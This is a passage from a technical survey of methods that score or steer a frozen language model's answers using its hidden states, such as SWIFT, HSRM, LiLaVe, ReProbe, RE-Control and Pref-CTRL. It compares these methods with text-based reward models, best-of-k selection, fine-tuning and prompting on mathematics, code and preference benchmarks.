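In the nine scored answers that Guo and colleagues print, the largest contributions, positive or negative, tend to come from numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and the marker that ends the model's turn. In one wrong solution to a problem about a cubic equation, the end marker had a gated reward of −18.6, far larger in magnitude than any other token's. Nine examples are not much evidence, but they suggest that SWIFT's score depends more on a few informative positions, many of them near the final answer, than on a line-by-line assessment of the argument.

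### One state per reasoning step

SWIFT scores each token separately, so its score can reflect a contradiction between two steps only if the generator's hidden states already do. HSRM, the hidden-state reward model of Li and Zhu, can compare steps directly. A program splits the solution at line breaks and similar delimiters and keeps the last-layer hidden state of the token just before each delimiter, which leaves at most 100 vectors per solution.

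HSRM projects each vector down to 256 numbers. A two-layer transformer encoder then combines information across the steps, and a linear function turns the average of its outputs into a score. HSRM has 2.1 million parameters when the generator is Qwen3-1.7B and about 3.4 million when it is Qwen3-14B.

For a problem with correct solutions $P$ and incorrect solutions $N$, the training loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\log\!\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right),$$

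where $s_i$ is the score of solution $i$. This is the preference loss $L_{QP}$ applied to every pair of a right and a wrong solution. Li and Zhu call it tie-safe because it never compares two correct solutions.

HSRM needs few training problems but many sampled solutions to each. Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions per training problem, using 500 problems for GSM8K and 150 for MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Increasing the GSM8K training set from 25 problems to 500 raised best-of-8 accuracy with Qwen3-1.7B from 83.4% to 86.2%, and within-problem AUC from 0.61 to 0.72.

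### How much the extra positions add

Li and Zhu also varied HSRM's input and trained a scorer of similar design on the text of the solution. The table gives best-of-8 results for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K and the standard deviation across training runs.

| Input | Accuracy | Within-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state, last layer | 86.11% ± 0.35 | 0.691 |
| Final hidden state, last four layers | 86.28% ± 0.88 | 0.715 |
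| Every step, last layer | 86.32% ± 1.08 | 0.714 |
| Every step, last four layers | 86.86% ± 0.74 | 0.724 |
| Text only | 82.23% ± 0.29 | 0.519 |
| Text and hidden states | 86.23% ± 0.60 | 0.707 |

Reading the hidden state at every step instead of only the last improved accuracy by 0.2 points with one layer and 0.6 with four, both within the variation between runs. The AUC rose slightly in both cases. The last hidden state therefore contains most of what HSRM can use on short school-level problems. Reading the other positions might help more with longer answers, but Li and Zhu report this comparison only for GSM8K.

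The scorer in the first row is also relevant to overfitting. Like the deeper probes in *Q-Probe*, it applied a network to a single vector. Its network was larger, with two million parameters, but it still ranked solutions well. Its training guarded against overfitting with early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

The encoder's size seems to matter little. Li and Zhu compared three encoders with 0.4, 0.7 and 2.1 million parameters, the smallest of which doesn't let the steps interact. On GSM8K, their accuracies differed by less than 0.4 points for each of four generators. On MATH-500, the largest encoder was best for only one generator.

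The gap between text and hidden states is much larger than any of these differences, but only HSRM benefited from pre-training. It received vectors from a generator that had already learned English, notation and arithmetic. Li and Zhu trained the text encoder, which had 2.6 million parameters, from scratch, so it had to learn all this from solutions to 500 problems. Its AUC of 0.519 means that it hardly learned to rank solutions at all. The experiment therefore shows that a small scorer needs features from a capable pre-trained model.

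The experiment does not show that hidden states contain information missing from the text. In principle the text is enough, because anyone with the generator's weights can recompute its hidden states from the prompt and the solution. The advantage of using the hidden states is that the generator has already computed them. Li and Zhu did not try the same encoder on another pre-trained model's hidden states, so it is also unclear whether the hidden states have to come from the generator.

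Li and Zhu also tested simpler signals, including a solution's log-probability, its length and the entropy of the model's predictions. For each of 16 combinations of generator and dataset, they picked whichever signal worked best. HSRM beat it in 12, tied in two and lost in two. This comparison favours the simple signals, because a user would have to choose one in advance. But HSRM's lead was never more than 2.4 points, and with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, choosing the shortest solution was only 0.4 points worse.

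### Which part of a long answer to use

Reading more of the output can even make a scoring model worse. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes a long trace of tentative reasoning before its final answer. Using MATH-500, Li and Zhu trained HSRM either on every step of the output or only on the steps after the thinking had ended.

| Generator | Steps used | Accuracy | Within-problem AUC |
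|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Whole output | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Final answer only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Whole output | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | Final answer only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

Li and Zhu plausibly suggest that hidden states in the middle of the thinking may reflect a false start that the model later corrects, whereas those after the thinking ends reflect the result. However, the large increase in AUC for the larger model had almost no effect on accuracy. The AUC within problems covers only problems with both right and wrong solutions, and a model that is right 87% of the time probably has few such problems in groups of eight solutions.

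In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well hidden states at different positions in a solution predict whether it is correct. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a separate classifier for each of five layers at each of the first and last 32 tokens. The choice of layer made little difference. The last tokens gave the best predictions, but even the first few did clearly better than chance, especially on MATH, probably because they reflected how hard the question was.

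From this map they built a verifier called LiLaVe, which reads the hidden states of the last 16 tokens at five layers, 80 in all. Its classifier uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier predicts whether the answer is correct from each hidden state separately, and LiLaVe averages the 80 predictions to get the score. In early experiments the trees worked better than logistic regression, a linear probe. Unlike SWIFT, LiLaVe has no learned gate, so every position counts equally.

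LiLaVe's AUC was between 0.78 and 0.93 on five sets of mathematics problems, but with larger numbers of samples, up to 16, best-of-$k$ using its score did worse than a plain majority vote. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that the cause is wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. The AUC also overstated how well LiLaVe could choose between answers to the same question, because it compared answers to different questions.

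LiLaVe worked better when combined with voting. In weighted majority voting, each sample adds its score to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. This was the best method on all four datasets tested, though on two it was only slightly better than an ordinary vote. LiLaVe can also reduce the number of samples needed. The model answers once, then draws more answers and takes a vote only if the score is low. Information about the question's difficulty is useful for that decision.

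*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores answers without training a scoring function. It takes the hidden states of all layers at the start and end of the thinking block and subtracts the first set from the second. It averages these differences over labelled correct answers to get $V_{\text{succ}}$, and over labelled incorrect ones to get $V_{\text{fail}}$. To judge a new answer, it measures how far the answer's difference $\Delta$ is from each average, taking the Euclidean distance at each layer and averaging over the layers.

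This is closer to a linear probe than it looks. With squared distances, and for a single layer,

$$\|\Delta-V_{\text{fail}}\|^2-\|\Delta-V_{\text{succ}}\|^2=2\,\Delta\cdot(V_{\text{succ}}-V_{\text{fail}})+\text{constant},$$

which is a linear score with the difference between the two averages as its coefficients. All answers to the same prompt also share the same starting state, so subtracting it would shift all their scores equally and leave their order unchanged. *CLUE* does not square its distances, so the match is not exact. But like a Q-probe, it ranks the answers to a question mainly by where each one ends. It has no coefficients to overfit by training, but it also can't learn that some directions or layers matter more than others.

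### Labels for single steps

SWIFT, HSRM, LiLaVe and *CLUE* all learn from one label per answer, whereas Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, train on a label for every reasoning step. They had Qwen3-8B and other models solve 10,800 mathematics problems three times each. A language model given the reference answer then marked each step as right or wrong. In one version this judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and in another it was the same model that wrote the solution.

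ReProbe has fewer than ten million parameters. It feeds features of every token into a small transformer, averages the results over the tokens of a step, and outputs the probability that the step is correct. The features are either the hidden states of all layers or a combination of logits and each token's attention weights on the five tokens before it. A linear probe on single tokens did worse on the same task. A transformer trained to label single tokens also did worse, which suggests that pooling over a step contributes to ReProbe's advantage, in addition to the larger network.

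Unlike a score for a finished answer, scores for steps can be used for tasks such as steering the model while it writes. Their benefit for choosing among finished answers is less clear. With Qwen3-8B, the versions using hidden states were better at finding faulty steps than those using logits and attention. But when Ni and colleagues used the scores to select answers, a version using logits and attention was the most accurate on average.

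In thinking mode, Ni and colleagues treated each sentence of the trace as a step and selected among ten answers from Qwen3-1.7B. Average accuracy on five datasets was 60.6%, up from 52.8% for a single sample. Choosing the answer by the model's own token probabilities, which requires no training, also gave 60.6%. HSRM's results also suggest that a long trace full of corrections is hard to score from its hidden states.

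### Comparison with reward models that read the text

The usual alternative is a reward model with billions of parameters, which processes the text of each answer from the beginning. Guo and colleagues compared SWIFT with six of these. The best on MATH was Skywork-Reward, which has about eight billion parameters. They also fine-tuned one, Eurus, on the sampled answers that SWIFT learned from. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with 4, 16 and 64 samples.

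| Dataset | One sample | SWIFT | Skywork-Reward | Fine-tuned Eurus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2 | 55.4 / 59.4 / 62.6 | 52.2 / 52.4 / 53.4 | 51.8 / 53.0 / 50.2 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 90.6 / 89.6 / 90.6 | 89.6 / 89.4 / 89.2 | 90.0 / 91.2 / 91.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | 53.6 | 69.6 / 77.0 / 77.0 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 79.2 | 68.8 / 72.8 / 69.8 |

On MATH with 64 samples, SWIFT solved 46 more of the 500 test problems than the best reward model. It lost by between two and eleven problems to the fine-tuned Eurus on GSM8K with 16 and 64 samples, and to Skywork-Reward with 64 samples on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. SWIFT also led on multiple-choice questions about code, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 47.6% to 85.0% with 64 samples, compared with 76.0% for the fine-tuned Eurus.

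Part of this lead comes from specialisation. SWIFT was trained on the same generator's answers to the same kind of question, while Skywork-Reward is meant for any model and many tasks. The fine-tuned Eurus is a fairer comparison, but Guo and colleagues tuned it with a very small LoRA, which raised its average accuracy on MATH only from 51.0% to 51.1%. More thorough fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

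There are also stronger models to compare against. Ni and colleagues tested how well different scores find faulty steps, and their tests included two of the six baselines, Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow-Deepseek. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect score. On mathematics, random scores got 0.13 and the two baselines got 0.31 and 0.32. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model (one that scores each reasoning step) trained mainly on mathematics, got 0.51. ReProbe got up to 0.50.

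Li and Zhu's strongest baseline was the same Qwen reward model. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K but fell behind on MATH-500, OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems) and especially AIME. HSRM had only 20 AIME problems to learn from, and it beat the best simple signal there only with the smallest generator. The reward model's size and specialist training probably explain much of its lead. If a generator cannot follow a problem, its hidden states may contain little about which attempt is correct, but a stronger model can still check the text.

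HSRM did better against EORM, a text verifier with about 55 million parameters, matching or beating it in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and dataset. But EORM has only two layers, so this comparison has much the same weakness as the one with the text encoder.

Large reward models lose part of their advantage outside the subject they were trained on. ReProbe was trained only on mathematics, but on planning and general-knowledge questions the version that used hidden states and the generator's own labels scored 0.67 at finding faulty steps, against 0.60 for the best reward model. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the test labels and the training labels for other versions of ReProbe, but not for this one, so a shared judge can't explain the result.

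The difference shrinks when the scores are used to select answers. Over eight datasets, a single sample from Qwen3-8B was right 59.8% of the time. The best reward models raised this to 61.5%, and the four versions of ReProbe raised it to between 61.9% and 62.8%. On the three mathematics datasets, the best reward model and the best ReProbe tied at 89.7%. An oracle would have averaged 75.8% over the eight datasets, so every scorer missed most of the possible improvement. *ReProbe* reports the oracle average as 72.1%, which does not match its individual figures.

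HSRM also transferred to new problems, though these were still in mathematics. When trained only on GSM8K or only on MATH-500, it came close to the seven-billion-parameter reward model on OlympiadBench and beat EORM with all four generators. All of these scorers stayed far below the oracle.

The two kinds of scorer make partly different mistakes, so combining them can help. Ni and colleagues used logistic regression to combine a reward model's score with ReProbe's. For one Qwen reward model, this raised the result for finding faulty steps from 0.59 to 0.61 on MATH and from 0.61 to 0.67 on GSM8K. Guo and colleagues rescaled SWIFT's and a reward model's scores to the same range and averaged them, which improved selection on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but not on MATH.

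Scoring an answer from hidden states takes far less computation than using a large reward model. Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM needs about five orders of magnitude less computation per answer than the seven-billion-parameter reward model. SWIFT can compute its score from two running totals, of $g_t r_t$ and of $g_t$, so it does not have to store the hidden states while the model writes. The speedup can be smaller than the reduction in computation or model size. ReProbe is at least 750 times smaller than the larger reward models, but its current implementation was only 2.6 to 25 times faster. Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extracting hidden states can itself slow generation down considerably.

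The drawback of scorers trained on hidden states, such as SWIFT, HSRM and ReProbe, is that they need new training for each generator. A reward model that reads text can score answers from any model, including one released after its training. Training a hidden-state scorer takes little compute, at four GPU-hours for ReProbe, but labels can cost more. Ni and colleagues put the price of their labels at $200 in one place and at more than $2,000 for DeepSeek-R1's labels in another. Their results suggest a way to avoid this expense, since the labels the generator gave its own steps worked about as well as DeepSeek-R1's.

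## Guiding the model while it writes

With best-of-$k$, the model finishes every answer before any are compared, even if a mistake in the first line has ruined a program. Scoring unfinished answers makes it possible to intervene earlier, either by making promising tokens more likely or by altering the hidden state from which the model computes the next token.

If a good answer depends on ten choices and the model makes each one correctly 10% of the time, it will write a good answer once in ten billion attempts, so no realistic number of samples will contain one. Guidance that raised each chance to 50% would produce a good answer about once in a thousand attempts.

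### The value of an unfinished answer

A value function predicts the reward of an answer from its beginning. For a prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of an answer, $y_{\le t}$, it is

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\,[\,r(x,y)\mid y_{\le t}\,].$$

The value of a partial answer is the average reward the frozen model would get if it finished that answer many times in its usual way. For a program with tests, this is the chance that the finished program will pass. Before the first token, the value is the model's average reward on the prompt, which measures how easy the prompt is, and after the last token it is the reward itself.

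Finishing the answer many times at every token would be too slow, so researchers train a network to predict the average reward. The simplest method takes finished answers from the frozen model and uses each answer's final reward as the target for all its beginnings. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) attributes this approach to an earlier method, FUDGE, and proves that it trains the network towards the right function when the answers come from the frozen model. The targets are noisy, however. If the average reward for a beginning is 0.36 and each answer's reward is 0 or 1, every target is off by at least 0.36.

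A second method uses the fact that the value of an unfinished answer is the average of its values one token later:

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\sum_z p_0(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V(x,y_{\le t},z).$$

This is a form of the Bellman equation. Training computes the right-hand side with the network's current estimates, treats the result as a constant, and moves the left-hand side towards it. The true reward enters only at the token that ends the answer, and repeated updates carry its information back to earlier tokens. These targets vary less, but they inherit the network's errors.

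Mudgal and colleagues average over every possible next token, as the equation requires. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the state that followed in the sampled answer. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) blends later estimates with the final reward, using the TD(λ) method. With λ set to 0.95, as in most of its experiments, the final reward makes up about 36% of the target 20 tokens before the end of the answer and less than 1% 100 tokens before the end.

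### From values to token probabilities

The next-token rule has the same form as the limit of softmax selection, with tokens in place of completions:

$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})=\frac{p_0(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\!\big(V(x,y_{\le t},z)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{z'}p_0(z'\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\!\big(V(x,y_{\le t},z')/\beta\big)}.$$

By the earlier argument, this is the best trade-off between a high expected value after the next token and a small KL divergence from the base model's next-token distribution. Mudgal et al. and Han et al. write the rule with $V$ multiplied by a coefficient, which corresponds to $1/\beta$.

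For example, say a model is writing a function that adds up a list of numbers, and only three tokens can come next. The table gives each token's base probability, its value (the chance that the finished program passes) and the result of applying the rule with $\beta=0.25$.

| Next token | Base probability | Value | $\exp(V/\beta)$ | New probability | Best whole-answer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
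| for | 0.600 | 0.2 | 2.23 | 0.185 | 0.346 |
| while | 0.300 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.307 | 0.411 |
| return | 0.100 | 0.9 | 36.60 | 0.507 | 0.243 |

The average value under the base probabilities is 0.36, which is the value before the token. Under the new probabilities the average is 0.65, and the divergence from the base distribution is 0.61 nats. A single sample now starts with "return" half the time, whereas at least one of two finished programs sampled from the base distribution would do so only 19% of the time.

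The last column shows the next-token probabilities of $\pi^*$, the best policy for whole answers, with the true reward as its score. It replaces $\exp(V/\beta)$ with the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the ways the answer might continue. The shift towards "return" is smaller because $\pi^*$ also adjusts the probabilities of later tokens, so a program that begins with "for" can often still get a high reward. The token rule scores each token as if the frozen model will write the rest without help, even though the same rule will be applied again at the next token.

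Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that the token-level problem is more restrictive than the whole-answer one. Han and colleagues present the rule as the solution to the whole-answer problem, but their derivation leaves out how each token choice affects later ones.

Like selection, guidance can never produce a token with a base probability of zero, but it makes rare answers much cheaper to reach.

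### Controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues tested the token rule on a small language model, PaLM 2-XXS. For the value function, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model to score unfinished text. The generator supplied only its next-token probabilities.

They also tried a compromise with best-of-$k$. The generator writes $k$ short continuations, the program keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats from there. A user can start reading after the first block instead of waiting for $k$ complete answers. When the reward was the length of a reply, choosing among six continuations per block matched best-of-50 in both reward and divergence. The bound on divergence helps explain this. Each choice among six candidates adds at most 0.96 nats of divergence, so three such choices add at most 2.88, close to the bound of 2.93 for best-of-50.

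It was harder to raise a reward based on human preferences. On prompts that test whether replies are helpful and harmless, changing token probabilities improved little on the baselines. Choosing among blocks helped substantially, but less than best-of-$k$. One likely reason is that best-of-$k$ used the reward model itself, which picked the preferred reply in 71% of test pairs, compared with only 63% for the value function.

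Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. In the earlier calculation, choosing the best of four tokens at each position raised the average reward from 0.5 to 0.94, but that assumed every token's score was exact. When the value function is noisy, each extra decision also adds a chance of following an error in its scores.

Because the value function takes text as input, it works with other generators. Mudgal and colleagues paired it with two different PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it performed about as well as best-of-$k$. When they added it to a generator they had already fine-tuned with DPO, eight continuations per block did about as well as 32 with the original generator. Value functions for different rewards can also be combined. Steering towards helpful and harmless replies made the replies longer, and adding a second score that penalised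 length corrected this but lowered the win rate.

### Value Augmented Sampling

The token rule needs a value for every token in the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. Value Augmented Sampling computes values for only the most likely tokens, typically 20, by appending each to the text. It gives all other tokens the average of these values. Leaving that average out made the results considerably worse. A likely explanation is that the 20 candidates would then all gain or lose probability relative to the remaining tokens merely because their average value was above or below zero.

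On summaries judged by GPT-4, Han and colleagues' method won an average of 49.1% of comparisons with best-of-128, so the two were about equal. It won 60% against PPO and 75% against the unguided model. In conversation, it again matched best-of-128 and won 55% of comparisons with DPO.

They estimate that guidance needs at least six times less computation than best-of-128. If running a seven-billion-parameter model on one token takes one unit of computation, each token of a guided answer takes 21 units, one for the generator and 20 for a value function of the same size. Best-of-128 takes at least 128 units. Guidance still takes about twenty times as much computation as writing one ordinary answer. A Q-probe that chooses among 48 answers takes about 48 units, because scoring them adds almost no computation.

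A smaller value function requires less computation. One with a billion parameters guided a seven-billion-parameter model to a 68% win rate over the same model without guidance, a lower rate than the larger value function achieved. A more accurate value function also leads to higher-reward answers. Increasing the training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples lowered the value function's squared error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the reward of the guided answers from 0.29 to 0.41.

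The method also works on some models whose weights are private. Han and colleagues obtained the five most likely next tokens and their scores from GPT-3.5's API, and used a one-billion-parameter value function to guide the model in calling a home-search tool. The success rate rose from 62.8% to 84.5% with one example in the prompt, and from 17.4% to 27.9% with none.

One network could output a value for every possible next token at once, which would take less compute. Han and colleagues tried this and got worse results, because rare tokens appear too seldom in the training data for the network to learn their values. Restricting the choice to likely tokens helped a lot. The same problem limits guidance in general, because the value function is trained on answers from the unguided model, and strong guidance leads to beginnings that are rare among those answers.

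### Which parts read hidden states

Controlled decoding and Value Augmented Sampling raise the reward of a frozen model, but neither reads its hidden states. Two later methods do.

| Method | Value function | Its input | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled decoding | A separate fine-tuned language model | Text | Token probabilities, or the choice among short continuations |
| Value Augmented Sampling | A separate language model, fine-tuned with LoRA | Text | Token probabilities |
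| RE-Control | A network with two or three layers | The frozen model's last-layer hidden state | That hidden state |
| Pref-CTRL | A network with three layers | The frozen model's last-layer hidden state | That hidden state |

A small probe on hidden states doesn't fit the token rule well. To compare 20 candidate tokens, it would need the hidden state after each one, so the frozen model would have to process all 20. Choosing among short continuations avoids this extra computation, because the model already computes most of the states the probe needs while writing them. A value function as small as a Q-probe could then score each continuation with almost no further computation. Mudgal and colleagues did not try this, since their value function was a full language model.

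### Moving the hidden state

Kong and colleagues use a small value function differently. Their method, RE-Control, calculates how a change in the hidden state would change the value, and moves the state in the direction that raises it. Let $h_t$ be the last-layer hidden state from which the frozen model is about to compute the next token. The edit $u$ starts at zero, and each step updates it by

$$u\;\leftarrow\;u+\alpha\,\nabla V(h_t+u),$$

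where the gradient $\nabla V$ is the direction in which the value rises fastest and $\alpha$ is the step size. After the last step, the model computes its next-token probabilities from $h_t+u$ instead of $h_t$. The weights stay frozen, and the whole procedure repeats at the next token.

Kong and colleagues' formulation also allows edits to the keys and values, the stored vectors that attention reads from earlier positions, but they edited only the last layer in their experiments. No later position reads that layer's output, so an edit there affects the rest of the answer only through the token the model picks. The edit is therefore another way of changing token probabilities. If $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, adding $u$ to the hidden state adds $Wu$ to the logits.

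Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control with Vicuna-7B, a model tuned for conversation, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4 judged whether the model's replies were better than the human-preferred replies in the dataset. The model's win rate was 57.6% without guidance and 75.6% with RE-Control. A version of controlled decoding reached 74.6% but took 32 hours to generate the replies, while RE-Control took 0.85 hours and the unguided model took 0.60. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden state reached 64.3%.

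With a second model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, RE-Control raised the win rate from 42.3% to 58.0%, and controlled decoding reached 49.6%. But controlled decoding had a higher average reward, 4.40 against 3.51, so ranking the two methods by reward gives the opposite order to ranking them by the judge's win rate.

### States outside the training data

Every state in RE-Control's training data comes from text that the model processed normally, so there is only one state for a given prompt and beginning of a response. The data therefore show which of these states tend to lead to high rewards, but not what happens when the state changes and the text stays the same. Since an edit changes only the state, the value function has to extrapolate.

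Prompt difficulty illustrates the problem. Suppose replies to harmless questions earn higher rewards than replies to dangerous ones, and one direction in the hidden state separates the two kinds of question. A value function trained by regression will use that direction because it predicts the reward. Moving the state along it raises the predicted value, but the question is as dangerous as before, and the next token may be no better. When a probe chooses among answers to one prompt, the information about the prompt that the answers share cancels out, but gradient ascent still moves the state along this direction because the gradient includes every direction that the value function uses.

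Small errors also add up. For example, a linear value function might have 4,096 coefficients, each wrong by 0.01, some too high and some too low. If the hidden states of natural samples vary independently by about 0.1 in each number, the errors shift a typical score by about 0.06, and the best of 48 samples gains about 0.14 from them. An edit that moved each number by 0.1 in the direction of its error would gain $4096\times0.01\times0.1\approx4.1$. Gradient ascent would gain somewhat less from the errors because it also follows the true signal, but the gradient it follows includes both.

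Selecting among sampled answers carries a more limited risk than editing the model's representations. Selection can pick a bad answer that happens to score well, but the model wrote that answer without interference, and choosing among 48 samples moves the policy at most 2.89 nats from the base model. Editing has no such limit. With a linear value function, the gradient is constant, so every step raises the predicted value by the same amount, even past the highest possible reward.

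Kong and colleagues start from an objective that subtracts $\lambda$ times the squared length of every edit, but in practice they drop this penalty and limit the edit by using a small step size $\alpha$ and a limited number of steps. The two approaches are equivalent for a linear value function. After $n$ steps the edit is $\alpha n$ times the gradient, which is also the optimum under a penalty of $\lambda=1/(2\alpha n)$. For a neural network they are only approximately equivalent, because the gradient changes from step to step.

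### Training on preferences

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) keeps RE-Control's update but trains the value function differently. The value function is a three-layer network. The first two layers each map 4,096 numbers to another 4,096, and the third outputs the value. The network has about 33.6 million parameters, some 8,000 times as many as a linear probe on the same state. The method takes 100 gradient steps for every token. If computing the value takes two operations per parameter and computing its gradient takes two more, these steps need about 13 billion operations, nearly as many as the seven-billion-parameter generator needs to produce the token.

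RE-Control trains its value function only on the rewards of the model's own replies. Pref-CTRL adds two losses that use pairs of replies from a preference dataset. If $s_w$, $s_l$ and $s_g$ are the final states of the preferred reply, the rejected reply and the model's own reply, the additions are

$$-\log\sigma\big(V(s_w)-V(s_l)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(V(s_g)-V(s_w)\big)^2.$$

The first is the pairwise loss that can also train a Q-probe. The second moves the value of the model's own reply towards the value of the preferred reply.

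Ashrafi and colleagues intend the second loss to prevent over-optimisation, but it applies to unedited states, so it does not limit the edit. It also conflicts with the original loss whenever the model's reply is worse than the preferred one. For example, if the model's reply has a reward of 0 and the preferred reply has a value of 2, the two losses together are lowest when the model's reply gets a value of 1. In the one setting where they report results for the second loss without the first, the win rate rose by 1.3 points under one judge but fell by about two points under each of the others. The average reward also fell.

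The main tests used 1,000 prompts each from the datasets HH-RLHF and SHP (Reddit questions with ranked comments). Language models judged whether each reply beat the human-preferred one. The table gives the percentage of wins for Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3, an eight-billion-parameter model, as judged by GPT-5.1, which gave the lowest win rates of the judges.

| Method | SHP, Vicuna | SHP, Hermes | HH-RLHF, Vicuna | HH-RLHF, Hermes |
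|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | 53.5 | 60.9 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Pref-CTRL | 53.7 | 61.4 | 74.6 | 73.6 |
| DPO | 56.3 | 65.8 | 81.2 | 75.8 |

With Vicuna on SHP, Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control by 0.2 points, or about two replies in a thousand. Ashrafi and colleagues mark the difference as statistically significant, which is hard to believe, because a lead that small could easily arise by chance if each prompt counts as a win or a loss. Pref-CTRL did lead in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and judge, though by 1.6 points or less in ten of them.

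Pref-CTRL came close to DPO in some settings, but these figures do not support the paper's conclusion that it matches DPO. With GPT-5.1 as judge, DPO was ahead in all four settings, by 2.2 to 6.6 points, and across the three judges it won ten of the twelve comparisons. This was not an especially strong version of DPO, because Ashrafi and colleagues trained it with a small LoRA. On HH-RLHF, Pref-CTRL did earn a higher average reward than DPO with both generators, but the reward came from the same reward model that had supplied the training targets for Pref-CTRL's value function.

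The main comparison also leaves out the unedited models, so it does not show how much the editing contributed to each win rate. In a separate test with Hermes on HH-RLHF, best-of-$k$ reached 72.1% under GPT-5.1, only 1.5 points below Pref-CTRL, but the paper does not state $k$.

The results fit the concern about large edits. With Hermes on HH-RLHF, the average reward peaked at a step size of 0.5 and at 100 steps. Larger values of either lowered it, though only slightly near the peak. Ashrafi and colleagues, who used a step size of 1 for SHP, list the need to tune these settings as a limitation because the best values may differ between domains.

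Pref-CTRL kept a lead of about two points over RE-Control on data from other sources, so the added losses do not seem to make the value function less general.

### Searching without a value function

Some newer methods search for a high-reward answer in a continuous space but do not train a value function. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) rewrites the best whole-answer policy in terms of an energy. In the notation used here, the energy of an answer is

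$$E(y)=-\log p_0(y\mid x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta},$$

so an answer has low energy if it is both likely and highly rewarded, and $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\exp(-E)$. The method samples from this policy with Langevin dynamics, which in its standard form repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy and adds random noise. The noise keeps the process from settling on a single answer. RE-Control, by contrast, makes its edits one token at a time.

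Kanai and colleagues also edit the last-layer hidden state, which they call the pre-logit, but find the edits by trial and error. Their method generates 32 complete answers, adding different random noise to the state at every position for each answer, and scores them with a reward model. It then averages the 32 sets of noise, giving more weight to those that led to higher rewards, and uses the result as the centre of the noise in the next round. After 32 rounds, it returns the best of the 1,024 answers.

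This avoids the main weakness of RE-Control because the reward model scores the finished text, not an edited state, though its scores can still be wrong for unusual text. However, the method needs the reward model at test time and must generate as many complete answers as best-of-1024, in sequential rounds.

With Llama-3-8B on SHP, the search reached an average reward of −1.39, compared with −2.38 for ordinary best-of-1024. Adding noise without moving its centre gave −2.30, so nearly all the improvement came from learning between rounds. In a small comparison judged by GPT-4, the search won 51% of the time and best-of-1024 won 42%. On HH-RLHF, the search reached only −2.45, compared with −2.62 for best-of-1024, and each method won 41% of the comparisons.

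Kanai and colleagues also ran RE-Control, and their results show how much its performance depends on the setup. With Vicuna on SHP, they measured an average reward of −5.67, while Ashrafi and colleagues measured −2.65 with the same reward model. On HH-RLHF, Kanai and colleagues measured the higher reward, −4.43 compared with −5.41. These gaps are far larger than Pref-CTRL's improvements over RE-Control, which were at most 0.2.

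## Comparison with fine-tuning and prompting

When Li and colleagues compared Q-Probe with fine-tuning and prompting, the probe chose among 48 samples per problem, while the fine-tuned and prompted models usually gave a single answer. The results therefore reflect differences in how the methods used computation as well as in how they adapted the model.

### Code and mathematics

The main test used Code Llama 7B and the 464 training problems of MBPP. For the prompting baseline, Li and colleagues put five successful programs from the training problems in the prompt. For the fine-tuning baseline, they used LoRA to train the model on its own successful programs. Both baselines used greedy decoding. Two other baselines scored 48 samples and returned the highest-scoring one. One prompted the frozen model to judge its own programs, and the other used a copy of the model trained with LoRA as a reward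 model. The probe in the table was trained with the policy-gradient loss.

| Method | Samples per problem | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| LoRA on successful programs | 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Prompted judge | 48 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| LoRA reward model | 48 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
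| Linear probe | 48 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Five examples and linear probe | 48 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Oracle (pass@48) | 48 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The 17-point gain that Li and colleagues report for MBPP is relative to one random sample. Greedy decoding also needs only one sample, and the probe beat it by 8 points on MBPP and 4 on HumanEval. The probe solved 20 more of the 500 MBPP problems than LoRA did, a lead of 4 points. An accuracy near 0.45 on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this lead is suggestive but not conclusive. On HumanEval, the probe solved only one or two more problems than the model with five examples in its prompt.

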